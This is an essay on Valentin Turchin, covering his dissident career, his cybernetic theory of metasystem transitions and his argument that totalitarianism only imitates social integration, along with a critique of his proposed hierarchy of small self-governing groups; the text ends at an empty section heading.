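# Valentin Turchin on totalitarianism as a false integration of people

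## Valentin Turchin, his two books and the idea of a metasystem transition

Valentin Fyodorovich Turchin (1931–2010) was a Soviet physicist and computer scientist who became a dissident, left the country in 1977 and spent the rest of his career in the United States. He set out his social theory in two books. *The Phenomenon of Science* is a history of evolution, from the first living cells to modern science, in the vocabulary of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations. *The Inertia of Fear* is a critique of Soviet society. Both books use the idea of what Turchin called a metasystem transition, in which separate systems join into a whole and a new level of control over them appears. He thought that evolution makes its large advances through such transitions, and that people were now going through one as they joined into a single society. He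 called the totalitarian state a "pseudosolution" to the problem of how to join them.

### From Obninsk to New York

Turchin took a degree in theoretical physics at Moscow University in 1952, then worked on neutrons and solids at the Physics and Energetics Institute in Obninsk, a science centre near Moscow. In 1964 he moved to the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, where he turned to computing and designed Refal, a programming language that came into wide use in the USSR. By the early 1970s he was one of the country's leading computer specialists, according to Loren Graham, the American historian of Soviet science who wrote the foreword to Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977).

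His political trouble began in 1968, when he was one of hundreds of scientists and other intellectuals who signed letters against the crackdown on dissidents that came before and during the invasion of Czechoslovakia. That year he also wrote the first version of *The Inertia of Fear*. In 1970 he joined the physicist Andrei Sakharov and the historian Roy Medvedev in an open letter calling for democratization. When the Soviet press attacked Sakharov in September 1973, Turchin was among the few who defended him. Graham recounts that Turchin's institute then denounced him, demoted him from laboratory head to senior research associate, and dismissed him in July 1974, after which he found that other employers had blacklisted him. His wife, a mathematician, supported the family. American universities offered him teaching posts in 1974 and 1975, but the Soviet government refused him an exit visa.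 The police searched his apartment and interrogated him.

Through these years Turchin chaired the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International. The American Institute of Physics dates the chapter from 1973 in its entry on another of its founders, the physicist Yuri Orlov. According to the same entry, Orlov spent 1977 to 1984 in a labour camp and two more years in Siberian exile, which suggests what Turchin risked. After years without work, Turchin accepted an offer to leave, as David Satter reported in a dispatch collected in *Never Speak to Strangers*. A Chronicle of Current Events (1977) listed him in *Those Who Have Left* under 14 October 1977. He joined the faculty of City College of New York in 1979. In 1990 he founded the Principia Cybernetica Project with the systems scientists Cliff Joslyn and Francis Heylighen to work out a philosophy based on evolution and cybernetics.

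### The order of the texts

Most of Turchin's political writing first circulated as samizdat, the Soviet practice of publishing without the censor. Readers retyped the texts they wanted to preserve, including whole books, and passed the copies on. The Bukovsky Archive's *The Stalinist void* puts the readership in the millions but acknowledges that nobody could count it. Turchin's pamphlet dates from 1968, which was an important year for samizdat. Corti (2018) recalls in *The Year 1968 in the History of Samizdat* that Sakharov's *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence and Intellectual Freedom* came out in samizdat that year, along with the first five issues of *A Chronicle of Current Events*, a bulletin that recorded arrests, trials and new underground writing.

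Turchin used one title for three rather different texts, and wrote the other book in between.

| Date | Text | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | *The Inertia of Fear* | Pamphlet in samizdat |
| About 1970 | *The Phenomenon of Science* | Russian manuscript, unpublished in the USSR |
| 1975–76 | *The Inertia of Fear: Socialism and Totalitarianism* | Rewritten at book length, in samizdat |
| 1977 | *The Phenomenon of Science* | English translation, Columbia University Press |
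| 1977 | *The Inertia of Fear* | Full Russian edition, Khronika Press, New York |
| 1981 | *The Inertia of Fear and the Scientific Worldview* | Enlarged English edition, Columbia University Press |

Sources disagree about which of Turchin's two books came first, but each is right about the text it refers to, because *The Inertia of Fear* was the title of both a pamphlet and a later book. Joslyn (1986), in a review of both books headed *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin*, refers to the pamphlet, calling it the first work and dating it to 1968. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transition Theory* refers to the later book and lists it after *The Phenomenon of Science*.

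Turchin developed *The Phenomenon of Science* during the 1960s, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's page on the book. A leading Soviet publisher accepted the manuscript and its reviewers praised it. The publisher dropped it only after the authorities turned against Turchin for other reasons. Graham insists that Turchin did not mean the book as a political statement, but it ends with a general attack on totalitarianism that does not apply the word to the Soviet Union.

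A Chronicle of Current Events (1975) summarised Part I of the rewritten *Inertia of Fear*, "Totalitarianism", in its *Samizdat Update, December 1975*, so that part slightly predates the book's usual date of 1976. According to the bulletin, Turchin described his views in the foreword as positivist and socialist, though not Marxist, and favoured gradual democratic change. The basic idea of Part I was that totalitarianism in the Soviet Union "ends up in a static regime", and much of it was a scientist's criticism of historical materialism, the official Marxist theory of history.

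Josephson (1983), reviewing *The Inertia of Fear and the Scientific Worldview*, names Guy Daniels as the translator of the 1981 edition and the 1977 Khronika Press book as its original. The English text has three parts, titled "Totalitarianism", "Socialism" and "Totalitarianism or Socialism?". Joslyn describes this edition as a revision with an expanded cybernetic theory of society. But the third part was not new in 1981. Radio Liberty's *Special programme* on the book (1978), dated 16 January, was a Russian reading of that part's last two chapters.

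### System, control, transition

Turchin built his vocabulary from basic definitions. In *The Initial Stages of Evolution*, the first chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, he defined a system as a material object made up of other objects, its subsystems. Since any object can count as a system, he emphasized the relation between whole and part. Cybernetics studies how the parts are related in space and how a change in the state of one part affects another over time. He called this organization in time control when it is purposeful.

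Turchin also used arithmetic to show why greater connection should be an advantage. His example is an animal with *n* receptors (sensory cells) and *n* effectors (cells that set off a muscle or gland), each either active or dormant. If each receptor connects to only one effector, and the connection can be positive or negative, the animal's nervous system can take 2^*n* forms, each a different way of behaving. If every effector can instead depend in any way on all the receptors, the number rises to 2^(*n*·2^*n*). That means 256 possibilities instead of 4 for two pairs, and nearly 17 million instead of 8 for three. Turchin concluded that the nervous system had always evolved toward greater centralization, but added that centralization alone is worth little. Nearly all of those connection patterns are useless, and neurons wired together in "one senselessly confused clump" would hardly help an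 animal survive. With a hundred receptors and a hundred effectors, trial and error could never search through the possibilities one by one, so Turchin's answer was a hierarchy built up one level at a time.

A metasystem transition adds a level. Turchin wrote that an organism at any stage has a highest controlling device, the most recent to evolve. Evolution multiplies this device, joins the copies A1, A2, A3 and so on into one whole, and produces by trial and error a new subsystem X that controls them. The whole is then a metasystem in relation to the A's. In the book's third chapter, *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, Turchin also defined the transition by what the organism does. The activity that was highest at the old stage comes under the control of a new kind of activity.

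Learning is his clearest example of a metasystem transition. In the simplest nervous systems, a sense cell connects directly to a muscle cell. A hydra, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, squeezes itself into a ball when pricked. More complex animals have layers of neurons in between, so their response can depend on an internal goal as well as on the stimulus. But as long as inheritance fixes the wiring, an animal can't learn from experience, and it will respond to the same situation in the same way however badly that turned out before. At the next stage, animals have components that change the connections during their lifetime.

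Turchin described Ivan Pavlov's conditioned reflex as follows. A dog has an inborn reflex to salivate at food. If a whistle sounds every time the food arrives, then after enough repetitions food and whistle lead to the same internal state, and because that state leads to salivation, the whistle alone is enough. The dog keeps the old reflex but can now change which signals set it off. Turchin called the making and unmaking of such connections "associating" and wrote the transition as a formula, control of reflexes = associating. In the formulas before it, control of position is movement, control of movement is irritability (the simple reflex), and control of irritability is the complex reflex. In those after it, control of associating is human thinking, and control of thinking is culture.

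Two features of these transitions matter for his politics. The first is that something once fixed becomes variable. Inheritance used to determine which response went with which signal, but now the animal can try new pairings and keep the ones that work. Turchin made the same point about the next step, from associating to thinking, in a passage that Principia Cybernetica Web's *Human thinking* reproduces. He wrote that only a small proportion of arbitrary associations prove useful, but that the environment could never have produced these directly. He described the change in strikingly political terms, as a revolution against the organism's "slavish obedience" to "environmental dictatorship".

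The second feature is that the units under control multiply and specialize. According to Turchin, control begins to form while the units are still few, and it then makes having more of them useful to the organism. He called this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level. Joslyn illustrates it with the human skull, which was enlarged by the growth of the brain after the transition to thought. As the units multiply, they also adapt to particular jobs and lose the ability to do others. A muscle cell or a nerve cell in an animal has given up functions that a free-living cell needs, because other cells now perform them. This loss of abilities makes the second feature a less comfortable precedent than the first for people joining a society.

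Joslyn admired the theory but had reservations. He disliked sentences that give nature tasks and methods, because they blur the claim that evolution is blind. He tried to define the transition formally, as the sorting of at least four subsystems into two or more groups, with fewer groups than subsystems. His definition records which group each subsystem belongs to but leaves out control, which is central to Turchin's idea. His most serious objection was to the last formula in the series. A new level is supposed to appear after the units it controls, but human culture probably did not arise after the human mind. Joslyn thought it beyond doubt that the two arose together, and noted that the individual and the collective coexist in almost all species. If he is right, the step from individuals to society fits the scheme less well than the step from reflexes to learning.

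The definition is also very broad. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, first written in 1993, Turchin and Joslyn required only that some number of copies of a system, possibly just one, come together with an additional mechanism that controls their behaviour and production. At the start, this control may only hold cells together. Their examples include the multicellular organism, human society and an army formed from conscripts, and they called the army a typical metasystem transition. Since conscripts do not choose to join, the definition does not exclude compulsory unions, and Turchin's case against totalitarianism has to rest on what the united whole is able to do afterwards.

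### The word "totalitarianism"

Italian opponents of Mussolini coined the term "totalitarian" in the 1920s, and the Fascists adopted it with pride. Hannah Arendt gave the concept philosophical weight in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), where she treated Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union as examples of a new form of government that rules by ideology and terror over people it has isolated from one another. In *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski listed its defining features: an official ideology, a single mass party, a terroristic police, monopolies on communication and weapons, and a centrally directed economy. From the 1970s on, social historians of the USSR, including Sheila Fitzpatrick and J. Arch Getty, objected that this account confused the regime's ambitions with its achievements. They found local officials who ignored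 Moscow, a party that could not keep track of its own members, and citizens who petitioned, traded favours and used official slogans for their own ends. Defenders of the term usually reply that it describes what such a state attempts.

Turchin's own usage is looser than the checklist. In the closing chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, he wrote that for totalitarianism "integration is everything and the individual is nothing". He meant a hierarchical state with an ideology that every citizen must accept as a personal worldview. Punishment for refusing may extend to killing but need not, so the word could still cover the Soviet Union of the 1970s, where mass terror had ended. The historians' objection also applies to Turchin, because his argument depends on how far such a state really shapes people's thinking, and it had not fully shaped the thinking of the samizdat readers who retyped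 *The Inertia of Fear*.

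## Why Turchin held that totalitarianism only imitates social integration

Turchin made his case against totalitarianism in a few pages near the end of *The Phenomenon of Science*, under the heading "Integration and Freedom". He began by complaining that in modern countries generally, science and engineering had put everyone within reach of everyone else, culture had become global, and nations had turned into enormous mechanisms that increasingly decided what their citizens needed, liked and thought. People felt that they were becoming standardized parts. For Turchin, the basic contradiction of social integration was that society has to draw people into an ever tighter whole while leaving each of them a free and creative personality. He believed that a society could do both. A totalitarian state sacrifices personal freedom and creativity to integration, and he argued that this eventually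 ruins the state.

### The argument in steps

The passage is a polemic, full of ulcers, stumps and severed heads, and Turchin did not lay out his premises one by one. They come to roughly this:

1. Integration is an evolutionary necessity. Without it, culture can't develop further and human power over nature can't grow.
2. In the human age, the free creative acts of individuals drive evolution.
3. So an integrated society can keep developing only if those acts continue and its new abilities arise through them.
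4. A totalitarian state achieves unity by erasing the differences between people, and this suppresses their creative acts.
5. A society that stops developing decays.
6. Therefore a totalitarian state must decay.

In "Integration and Freedom", Turchin left out the fifth step and moved directly from the loss of creativity to the conclusion that the totalitarian state is "doomed to rot and decay". The missing premise, "all that does not develop perishes", appears in Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which he wrote with Joslyn in 1989.

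Turchin thought that people had to integrate if they were to develop further, but not that history forces them to unite. He took the laws of nature to be probabilistic and thought that the most general ones mainly rule things out, such as further development without integration. His best evidence was science, which consists of models of reality that no mind could have built alone. He called it the super-brain of humanity. In the manifesto, he and Joslyn likewise described language as a common extension of everyone's brain that preserves what earlier generations learned.

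Turchin defined a creative act as one that goes beyond the existing system of control. The same act can be creative the first time and mechanical once people have rules for doing it, so he did not call stereotyped articles or routine computation creative. "Creativity is a metasystem transition," he wrote. By this definition, having a new idea is a small-scale version of what happens in evolution. The manifesto adds that the variation and selection that make life more complex used to happen through natural selection and now take place in the human brain.

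Turchin held that one person's idea can matter among billions because people are not independent of one another. He was answering the argument that each of the world's 3 billion people (his figure) contributes one three-billionth of the outcome, and that by the law of large numbers these contributions average out. He replied that the law applies only to independent units. In a strongly connected system, small differences can grow step by step, as in the old rhyme where a missing horseshoe nail leads to the defeat of an army. It follows, although Turchin did not draw the conclusion, that integration increases what a single person can do. This helps his case that integration and individual freedom belong together, but it also means that a tightly connected society magnifies a dictator's mistakes.

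The third step relies on an analogy with cells, which keep living and dividing inside the organism they form. Turchin called the free creative act the "biological" function of a human being and concluded that an integrated society must not violate it.

### The totalitarian person

Turchin used psychology to show how a state could suppress creativity. A totalitarian state allows people only as much freedom as they need to carry out orders, and it tries to produce people who suit it. According to Turchin, such a person is distinguished by a set of prohibitions he cannot violate. He may be a scientist who is curious about everything except certain subjects. He may be ready to die for his country and still tremble before its leader. He may consider himself honest, say what he knows to be a lie, and never connect the two. He may even kill in the belief that "it is necessary", and go to great lengths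 to avoid asking whether it really is.

These prohibitions also have a place in the theory of metasystem transitions. Earlier in the same chapter, Turchin wrote that norms of behaviour in primitive society worked like an animal's instincts. People took them as given, and they changed without anyone intending it. Critical thinking was a further metasystem transition, which let people ask what they ought to want. A person who can't ask whether something is necessary has lost that ability. So the totalitarian state, as Turchin portrayed it, adds a level of control above people while disabling the one that critical thinking had created within them.

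But his examples mix two different conditions. The scientist who loses his curiosity no longer has certain thoughts, while the man who knowingly lies still has them but keeps them to himself. If most citizens resemble the scientist, the state has destroyed a source of new ideas, but if most resemble the liar, that source still exists and could reappear once it was safe to speak.

Turchin did not say how common either condition was. He offered more evidence in *The Inertia of Fear*, whose first part, according to *A Chronicle of Current Events*, drew on examples from life, especially his own. His experience makes him a good witness to what happened in Soviet research institutes, but it is a narrow basis for a claim about the psychology of a whole population.

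Fear explains some of the obedience, but Turchin thought that people also got a feeling of belonging to an enormous organized whole in return. He believed that human beings have an inborn need for social integration and that a totalitarian state partly satisfies it.

Joslyn sets out a theory of goals that helps explain this need. People want one thing for the sake of another. Someone might turn on a light to read a report, read the report to prepare for a meeting, and prepare for the meeting to do well at work. As Joslyn presents Turchin's view, the chain has to end in something larger than the person, such as a god or society itself. Turchin called the emotions attached to such goals religious. People receive most of these goals from their culture, but they are free to reject them.

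A totalitarian state offers an answer to that last question and punishes people who look for another. Turchin considered it dangerous because it imitates something that people need and that evolution requires. This gives it a stronger hold on people than fear alone would.

### How individualism and totalitarianism produce each other

Turchin saw individualism as the counterpart of totalitarianism. By individualism he meant the view that society is only a way for people to coexist peacefully and benefit. He didn't think this was enough to build a healthy society on, because it gives life no higher meaning. According to Turchin, individualism survives as a parasite on traditional religions, which are hostile to it in principle but tolerate it as a human weakness. He argued that when these religions collapse, individualism grows enormously, people become cynical, and they eventually turn to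 totalitarianism in protest.

The way back begins with someone who has grown up under totalitarianism and realizes that he is a slave. He wants no more unity, military might or comradeship, only to live as he likes. But he is afraid of punishment, so he only imagines shouting this, or at most whispers it. Turchin had little sympathy for this "miserable and cowardly individualist living in a totalitarian state", who believes in nothing and therefore submits to everything.

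This second character reads like someone Turchin had met. The first half of the cycle is more schematic, and it fits Russia, the country he knew best, rather badly. Most Russians in 1917 were peasants, many of whom held land in common, so it is hard to see the revolution as a protest by people whom individualism had left without meaning. Germany in the early 1930s may fit better, but Turchin named no country in the passage.

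The second half also has a gap, because a person who submits to everything doesn't bring down a state. A totalitarian regime that turns believers into frightened egoists may lose their enthusiasm but keep their obedience, and then the cycle stops. The title of *The Inertia of Fear* describes a society stuck at about that point.

There is also a wide range between Turchin's two extremes. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995), a paper that applied his idea of the metasystem transition to society, traced the difficulty of integration to competition. Similar systems compete in ways that make them lose more in total than they gain. Shared controls can get them to cooperate, but people who cooperate still compete with one another, so they remain ambivalent about social life and only weakly integrated. If that is right, human societies are usually half-integrated, and a country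 can stay that way for a long time without moving to either extreme.

Turchin thought people could escape the circle only by making integration a conscious aim while preserving and developing creative freedom.

### Why no level of control may be final

Turchin also worried that humanity might fall into the trap of an absolutely stable society whose members felt absolutely happy. He thought this could happen because people were already manipulating others' desires and would get better at it as research revealed how the brain works. He took this picture from the novelists Yevgeny Zamyatin and Aldous Huxley. In Zamyatin's *We*, written in 1920–21, the state surgically removes its citizens' imagination. In Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), it conditions them from before birth and supplies a drug for any unhappiness that remains.

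A critic who objected to totalitarianism because it makes people suffer would have little to say against Huxley's world. Turchin could object to it because his standard was development. He wanted guarantees that no control structure is the highest one "finally and irreversibly". However large a system becomes, a further metasystem transition in relation to it has to remain possible. (The heroine of *We* makes a similar point when she says that there is no last revolution, just as there is no last number.)

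Turchin contrasted human society with that of ants, which he considered absolutely stable. He did not see this stability as a merit of its organization. Ants have almost no brains to connect, so joining them together produces no new ability. He admitted that people might also prove unsuitable for integration, and that humanity might already be in a dead end without knowing it.

Since nobody can tell in advance which paths are dead ends, Turchin advised preserving as many variations as possible, if only in miniature, and never cutting off a possibility irreversibly. He compared evolution to wandering in a labyrinth, where travellers should mark their route with phosphorescent dye so that they can return to a turning they passed. Historians mark society's route, but he doubted that written records were enough and suggested that people might need to try several solutions to each social problem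 side by side.

Other dissidents were less wary of stability. Orlov, Turchin's colleague in the Moscow chapter of Amnesty, argued in a samizdat essay that people should strive only for social structures that could be considered stable in the long run. In December 1975, A Chronicle of Current Events summarized the essay directly after Turchin's book. The two positions are compatible if the lasting structure is a procedure for making changes, such as regular elections. But such a procedure is a kind of highest level, so Turchin's rule would require that people be able to replace it too.

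Turchin came close to breaking the rule himself. The thought of humanity running forever like a gigantic clock, with people as its replaceable parts, made him feel sick, and he wondered whether his descendants would feel the same. He wrote that perhaps those who feel the need for development now should try to perpetuate the feeling. If they succeeded, they would fix the highest value of every later generation. Turchin asked how anyone could carry out such a decision but did not answer.

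### What could make an integration false

A metasystem transition requires only that units join under a new level of control, willingly or not. The Soviet state qualifies because it joined more than 200 million people under a party and a planning apparatus that controlled much of what they did. In the manifesto, Principia Cybernetica calls such a transition "by definition, a creative act", but this refers to how the new level comes into being. The Soviet case meets this condition too, because the Bolsheviks created something that had not existed before, whether or not the people living under it could create anything.

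The phrase "false metasystem transition" is therefore an interpretation of Turchin's view and does not occur in his chapter. He called totalitarianism a "pseudosolution" and "the abortion of social integration", and both terms are compatible with the appearance of a new level of control. A pseudosolution fails to solve a problem, in this case how to combine integration with freedom, while an abortion ends something that had really begun. The Soviet state could thus be a genuine metasystem without solving that problem.

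Joslyn quotes a definition from *The Inertia of Fear* that describes socialism, which Turchin favoured, as a religion whose supreme goal is the integration of mankind. A totalitarian state can proclaim the same goal, so real integration has to differ from the imitation in how the integrated whole works. Turchin's writings suggest a few ways to test for that difference.

One test is whether integration frees people's thinking or fixes it in place. It comes from Turchin's general account of transitions, in which something once fixed becomes variable. The Soviet record is mixed. The state taught tens of millions of people to read and trained scientists quickly. According to Turchin's chapter, the number of people working in science doubled every 7 years in the USSR, compared with every 10 in the United States and every 15 in Western Europe. But the state also did not allow people to question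 its ideology or leaders, and Turchin lost his career after defending Sakharov.

An international scientific community does better because its members routinely doubt one another's results. Turchin recognized that such a community can also stifle thought. When researchers lack clear principles for planning their work, he wrote, prestige and personal contacts often determine which work goes ahead. Still, a physicist who rejects the prevailing theory risks being ignored, which is far less severe than being sent to a labour camp.

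Another test is whether the whole gains new abilities through the creativity of its members. Science passes most clearly, because individual discoveries add up to something no single scientist could have produced. The Soviet state passes in places. It put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, and Turchin developed Refal there. But his figures on scientific manpower only count people and don't measure their creativity. He also reported that examiners rejected 40 percent of applications to certify inventions in coal-combine design in 1946, and 85 percent by 1961, because they repeated earlier work. By his definition, repetition is not creativity. He blamed poor circulation of information. He also cited American estimates that 10 to 20 percent of research and experimental design work was avoidable for the same reason, so such waste doesn't prove that a state is totalitarian.

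The last question is whether people can replace the highest level of control. It follows from Turchin's rule that no level be final. In his own plan for society, as Joslyn describes it, the members of any group could recall a representative from any level above them. The Soviet party could replace its leader, as it did when it removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, but the constitution of 1977 wrote the party's own leading role into law. Scientists, by contrast, discard theories and let journals close. Turchin counted about 50,000 scientific periodicals founded by the start of the 1960s, of which 30,000 were still appearing in 1966.

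It is unclear, though, whether a scientific community has a highest level of control at all. Turchin complained that its forms of organization had grown up by tradition, and he called for a new metasystem transition, the scientific control of science, which by his own account was not yet complete. Science did well on freedom, where the Soviet state did poorly, but it had little of the state's central control. Perhaps free bodies pass these tests because they are only loosely integrated, in which case Turchin had no example of the society he recommended, one that is both tightly integrated and free. He could fairly have answered that shared methods and the judgement of colleagues control scientists quite effectively with nobody in command, but this would mean that integration need not involve anything like a state.

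### Whether "must decay" is a prediction

Part of Turchin's conclusion is nearly true by definition. If creativity means going beyond the existing system of control, and a totalitarian state by definition treats every manifestation of individual activity as a potential danger, then such a state opposes creativity whatever the evidence. A defender of the claim could dismiss any Soviet scientific achievement by saying that the state wasn't being totalitarian in that laboratory. Testing the claim would require measuring how much a state suppresses its citizens separately from how creative they are, and then checking whether more suppression goes with less creativity.

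Turchin's portrait of the totalitarian scientist suggests that a totalitarian state may be able to allow a lot of creative freedom in physics and hardly any in politics. The scientist loses his curiosity near certain subjects, so presumably he keeps it in others. And a state that allows people the freedom they need to carry out instructions will have to allow quite a lot of it if they are instructed to build a rocket.

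The best defense of Turchin is that nobody can know beforehand where important new ideas will come from, so a ruler who closes off a subject gives up discoveries he can't foresee. He also closes off the study of his own rule, which makes it harder to find out what he is doing wrong. This is a good argument, but it implies only that such a state will be especially bad at correcting its leaders' mistakes, whatever its engineers achieve, and not that it will decay in general.

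The claim that whatever stops developing will decay is empirical and doubtful, since many things evidently persist after they stop developing. Ant society, Turchin's own example, neither develops nor perishes. In a passage on the future of humanity, the Principia Cybernetica manifesto also points out that plankton and other simple organisms still make up most of the living matter on Earth, and predicts that most people will live on as "human plankton" beside the few who integrate.

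Turchin's predictions about the fate of totalitarianism do not fully agree. In 1975 he expected it to become static. In *The Phenomenon of Science* he wrote that the totalitarian state is doomed to rot, but a few pages later he feared a controlled society that would be absolutely stable. In 1989 he and Joslyn wrote of an "evolutionary dead end" and added that what does not develop will not survive. Stagnation and decay call for different evidence, since a static regime could last for centuries while a rotting one should get visibly worse, and only decay gives citizens a reason to expect that waiting will help.

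In the foreword to the rewritten *Inertia of Fear*, as quoted in *A Chronicle of Current Events*, Turchin wanted critics to trace a path out of the "dead end" towards changes that had been maturing for a long time, and not to oppose the rulers as a hostile force. This advice would make little sense if decay were certain. It fits better with his view that small actions can have large effects, and with reading "doomed" to mean that the state will decay unless it stops being totalitarian. Orlov, in an essay that the *Chronicle* summarized beside Turchin's, was gloomier. He forecast that totalitarianism would spread further through the world on a socialist basis, though he did not think the situation hopeless.

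Turchin also did not say when a totalitarian state would fall. The Soviet Union fell after about seventy years, which fits his claim, but a fall after three hundred years would fit it too. To count the collapse as evidence for his claim, one would have to show that the loss of creativity caused it, as he argued.

### Whether evolution can supply a value

By Turchin's reasoning, even the certainty that a totalitarian state would decay could not by itself show that it was wrong. In the same chapter he wrote that science can't answer the question "What must be done?" without an "if" or an "in order that". He borrowed an example from an American philosopher, that nobody can choose a train by studying the timetable without knowing where they want to go. Turchin held that the supreme goal has to come from an act of will. Hume had made much the same point in the eighteenth century when he objected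 to writers who slide from what is to what ought to be.

Turchin nevertheless tried to get from evolution to ethics. He thought that evolution generally moves towards more complex organization, and argued that teachings whose goals conflict with this direction will disappear without a trace. He then raised an objection himself: "Really, why should I care about the plan of evolution?" His answer was the will to immortality. People know that they will die, and they protest against it. Someone who accepts the scientific picture can't believe in an immortal soul, but can hope to survive through a lasting contribution to the world. Turchin concluded that the highest good is a constructive contribution to the evolution of the universe.

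This is consistent with his statement about science, because the whole argument is conditional. People who want to leave a lasting contribution have a reason to oppose a system that prevents people from making one. Turchin admitted that no logic could compel a person who lacks this wish. He called such a person a Philistine and predicted that he would pass from the stage without a trace, though this would trouble only someone who cared about leaving one.

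The appeal to what survives is weaker. A teaching's survival doesn't show that it is good, and Turchin would hardly have changed his mind about totalitarianism if it had proved durable, since he feared a permanently stable society. He evidently valued development rather than durability, and he had to choose development as his standard before he could draw any political conclusions from evolution.

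Turchin wrote that people should cast aside traditional values as ruthlessly as they suppress animal instincts wherever those values conflict with the highest good. His argument therefore protects freedom only because it is useful, as the source of the creative acts that drive evolution. If a state could get new ideas another way, or from a small privileged group, the argument would give it no reason to leave everyone else free.

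Turchin had a second ground for defending freedom. He wrote that totalitarianism makes people lose their "human essence", and in the manifesto he and Joslyn called freedom precious and "the essence of life". This argument would protect uncreative citizens as well as inventors, but it is hard to reconcile with another part of the chapter, where Turchin attacked the theory that human nature contains spiritual values. He argued there that nature gives human beings no goals, only an inborn ability to control their own associations, which they can use in many different ways. A person who chooses obedience is still using that ability, so Turchin could condemn the choice but could not, on his own account, prove it wrong from human nature.

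## Turchin's plan for free integration and the charge that it is totalitarian too

Turchin wanted to replace the totalitarian state with a socialist society whose members would share a supreme goal and govern themselves through small groups of people who knew one another well. He thought such a society could be both closely integrated and free. Several Western reviewers of *The Inertia of Fear*, however, saw a distaste for liberal democracy in the book. In 1989, Turchin and Joslyn extended the idea to the distant future, and the computer scientist Joseph Goguen found signs of a totalitarian ideology in what they wrote.

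### A religion made of desires

Turchin called socialism a religion. As Joslyn explains, he used "religion" to mean the desires at the top of a person's hierarchy of goals, whereas most definitions make it a set of beliefs, usually about a spiritual reality. Turchin left beliefs to science, which he thought could rule out a goal but never supply one. Turchin (1991) later granted that knowledge can make a decision almost inevitable, but still held that people are free to set any goal, whatever they know.

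Soviet ideologists claimed to deduce their goal from the laws of history, so they had to regard anyone who opposed communism as ignorant, hostile or ill, and Soviet psychiatrists did diagnose some dissidents as insane. In Turchin's scheme, by contrast, a person who rejects socialism has not made an error that an expert could correct.

The rest of his definition is less reassuring, because he wrote that socialists all put the good of society above everything else, as "the highest goal that the individual can and should have". That sounds rather like the creed he attributed to totalitarianism, for which integration is everything. He did leave open what the good of society consists of, and he thought people could refuse the goal. But under his definition, a society with this religion could either leave those people in peace or make their lives miserable, depending on its institutions.

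On 29 December 1977, Radio Liberty broadcast readings to the Soviet Union from Turchin's chapters on the transition to socialism, the evolution of the state, and social integration in the USSR and in Western countries. His friend Orlov had already proposed a different kind of socialism. According to A Chronicle of Current Events, Orlov thought that a monopoly on economic initiative was almost the same as a monopoly on political initiative, and he wanted to decentralize both while doing without private property. His proposal addresses a problem that elections alone can't fix. If the state is the only employer, it can ruin a critic without arresting him, as Turchin found when no institute would hire him. The plan Joslyn describes is about how people choose their representatives, so it would need something like Orlov's proposal as well.

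### Groups of ten

Turchin started by distinguishing two kinds of relationship, m-bonds and v-bonds. People have m-bonds with those they merely know of, such as acquaintances and celebrities. They have v-bonds with family, friends, lovers and colleagues, with whom they are in close emotional or intellectual contact. V-bonds take a long time to form, and nobody can maintain many of them, but Turchin thought them the most creative and productive relationships. He complained that representative government relies on m-bonds. Voters know their leaders through the media, and legislatures bring strangers together for brief terms.

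Turchin proposed to build all of society from v-bonds. The basic unit is a v-group, in which all members have close relationships with one another. The lowest groups would probably consist of relatives and close friends. Each group would choose one member by consensus to join a group at the next level while remaining in the old one. The members of the new group would have time to get to know one another before choosing their own delegate. The process would repeat until a single group remained at the top.

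Joslyn works out how tall this structure would be. Suppose that there are *N* people in groups of *v*. The lowest level has *N/v* groups, the next has *N/v*², and so on, until *v* multiplied by itself *d* times equals *N*. The number of levels is therefore

*d* = log *N* / log *v*.

A person has *v* − 1 close ties in each group, and the person at the top belongs to one group at every level, so that person needs

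*r* = *d*(*v* − 1)

close ties altogether. For a world of 5 billion people in groups of ten, Joslyn gets 9.7 levels and 87.3 ties for what he calls the president of the world. Real levels come in whole numbers, which makes it ten levels and 90 ties. Other group sizes give these results for the same population:

| People in a group (*v*) | Levels (*d*) | Close ties of the top delegate (*r*) | Pairs in each group who must be close |
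|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.3 | 40.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 55.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 87.3 | 45 |
| 12 | 9.0 | 98.9 | 66 |
| 15 | 8.2 | 115.5 | 105 |

The number of ties the person at the top must maintain depends much more on the size of the groups than on the size of the population. Doubling the population adds only about a third of a level to a hierarchy of groups of ten, or fewer than three ties at the top. Joslyn says that the number of v-bonds a person can maintain is certainly more than one or two and less than 100. Groups can have at most twelve members if the top delegate is to have fewer than 100 ties.

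But 100 is only an upper bound, and the real limit on close ties may be far lower. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar, known for his estimate that people can maintain about 150 relationships of all kinds, puts the number of close friends nearer to fifteen. If he is right, no group size would make the plan work on a world scale, because even with groups of two the top delegate would need 32 close ties. If the limit were 50, twelve levels of groups of five could include 244 million people, slightly more than the Soviet population in the 1970 census, and the top delegate would need 48 close ties. Turchin's scheme is therefore more plausible for a large country than for mankind, and only if the groups are very small.

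In a hierarchy of tens, nine people out of ten would belong to only one group and need just nine close ties. But all 45 pairs in a group of ten have to be close, and friendships seldom form such neat circles. Someone's oldest friend may dislike her sister, and some people don't have nine friends.

The Dutch engineer Gerard Endenburg, who also drew on cybernetics, ran his family's electrical company on similar lines from about 1970. Small circles of employees made decisions when nobody had a serious objection and sent representatives to the circle above. This suggests that the structure can work where people already work together and can leave for another job, but a country has neither advantage.

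The power of recall makes the plan democratic. In Joslyn's words, the members of any group could recall "any representative member from any higher level". Taken literally, this would allow any group of ten to dismiss the president of the world, so Turchin presumably meant that a group could recall a person who had risen from it. Even then, the top delegate would still belong to the group of friends and relatives where he started, and its nine other members could remove him from every level above, which billions of other people could not do. Anyone who wanted to remove or control him could threaten those nine.

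### What the soviets lacked

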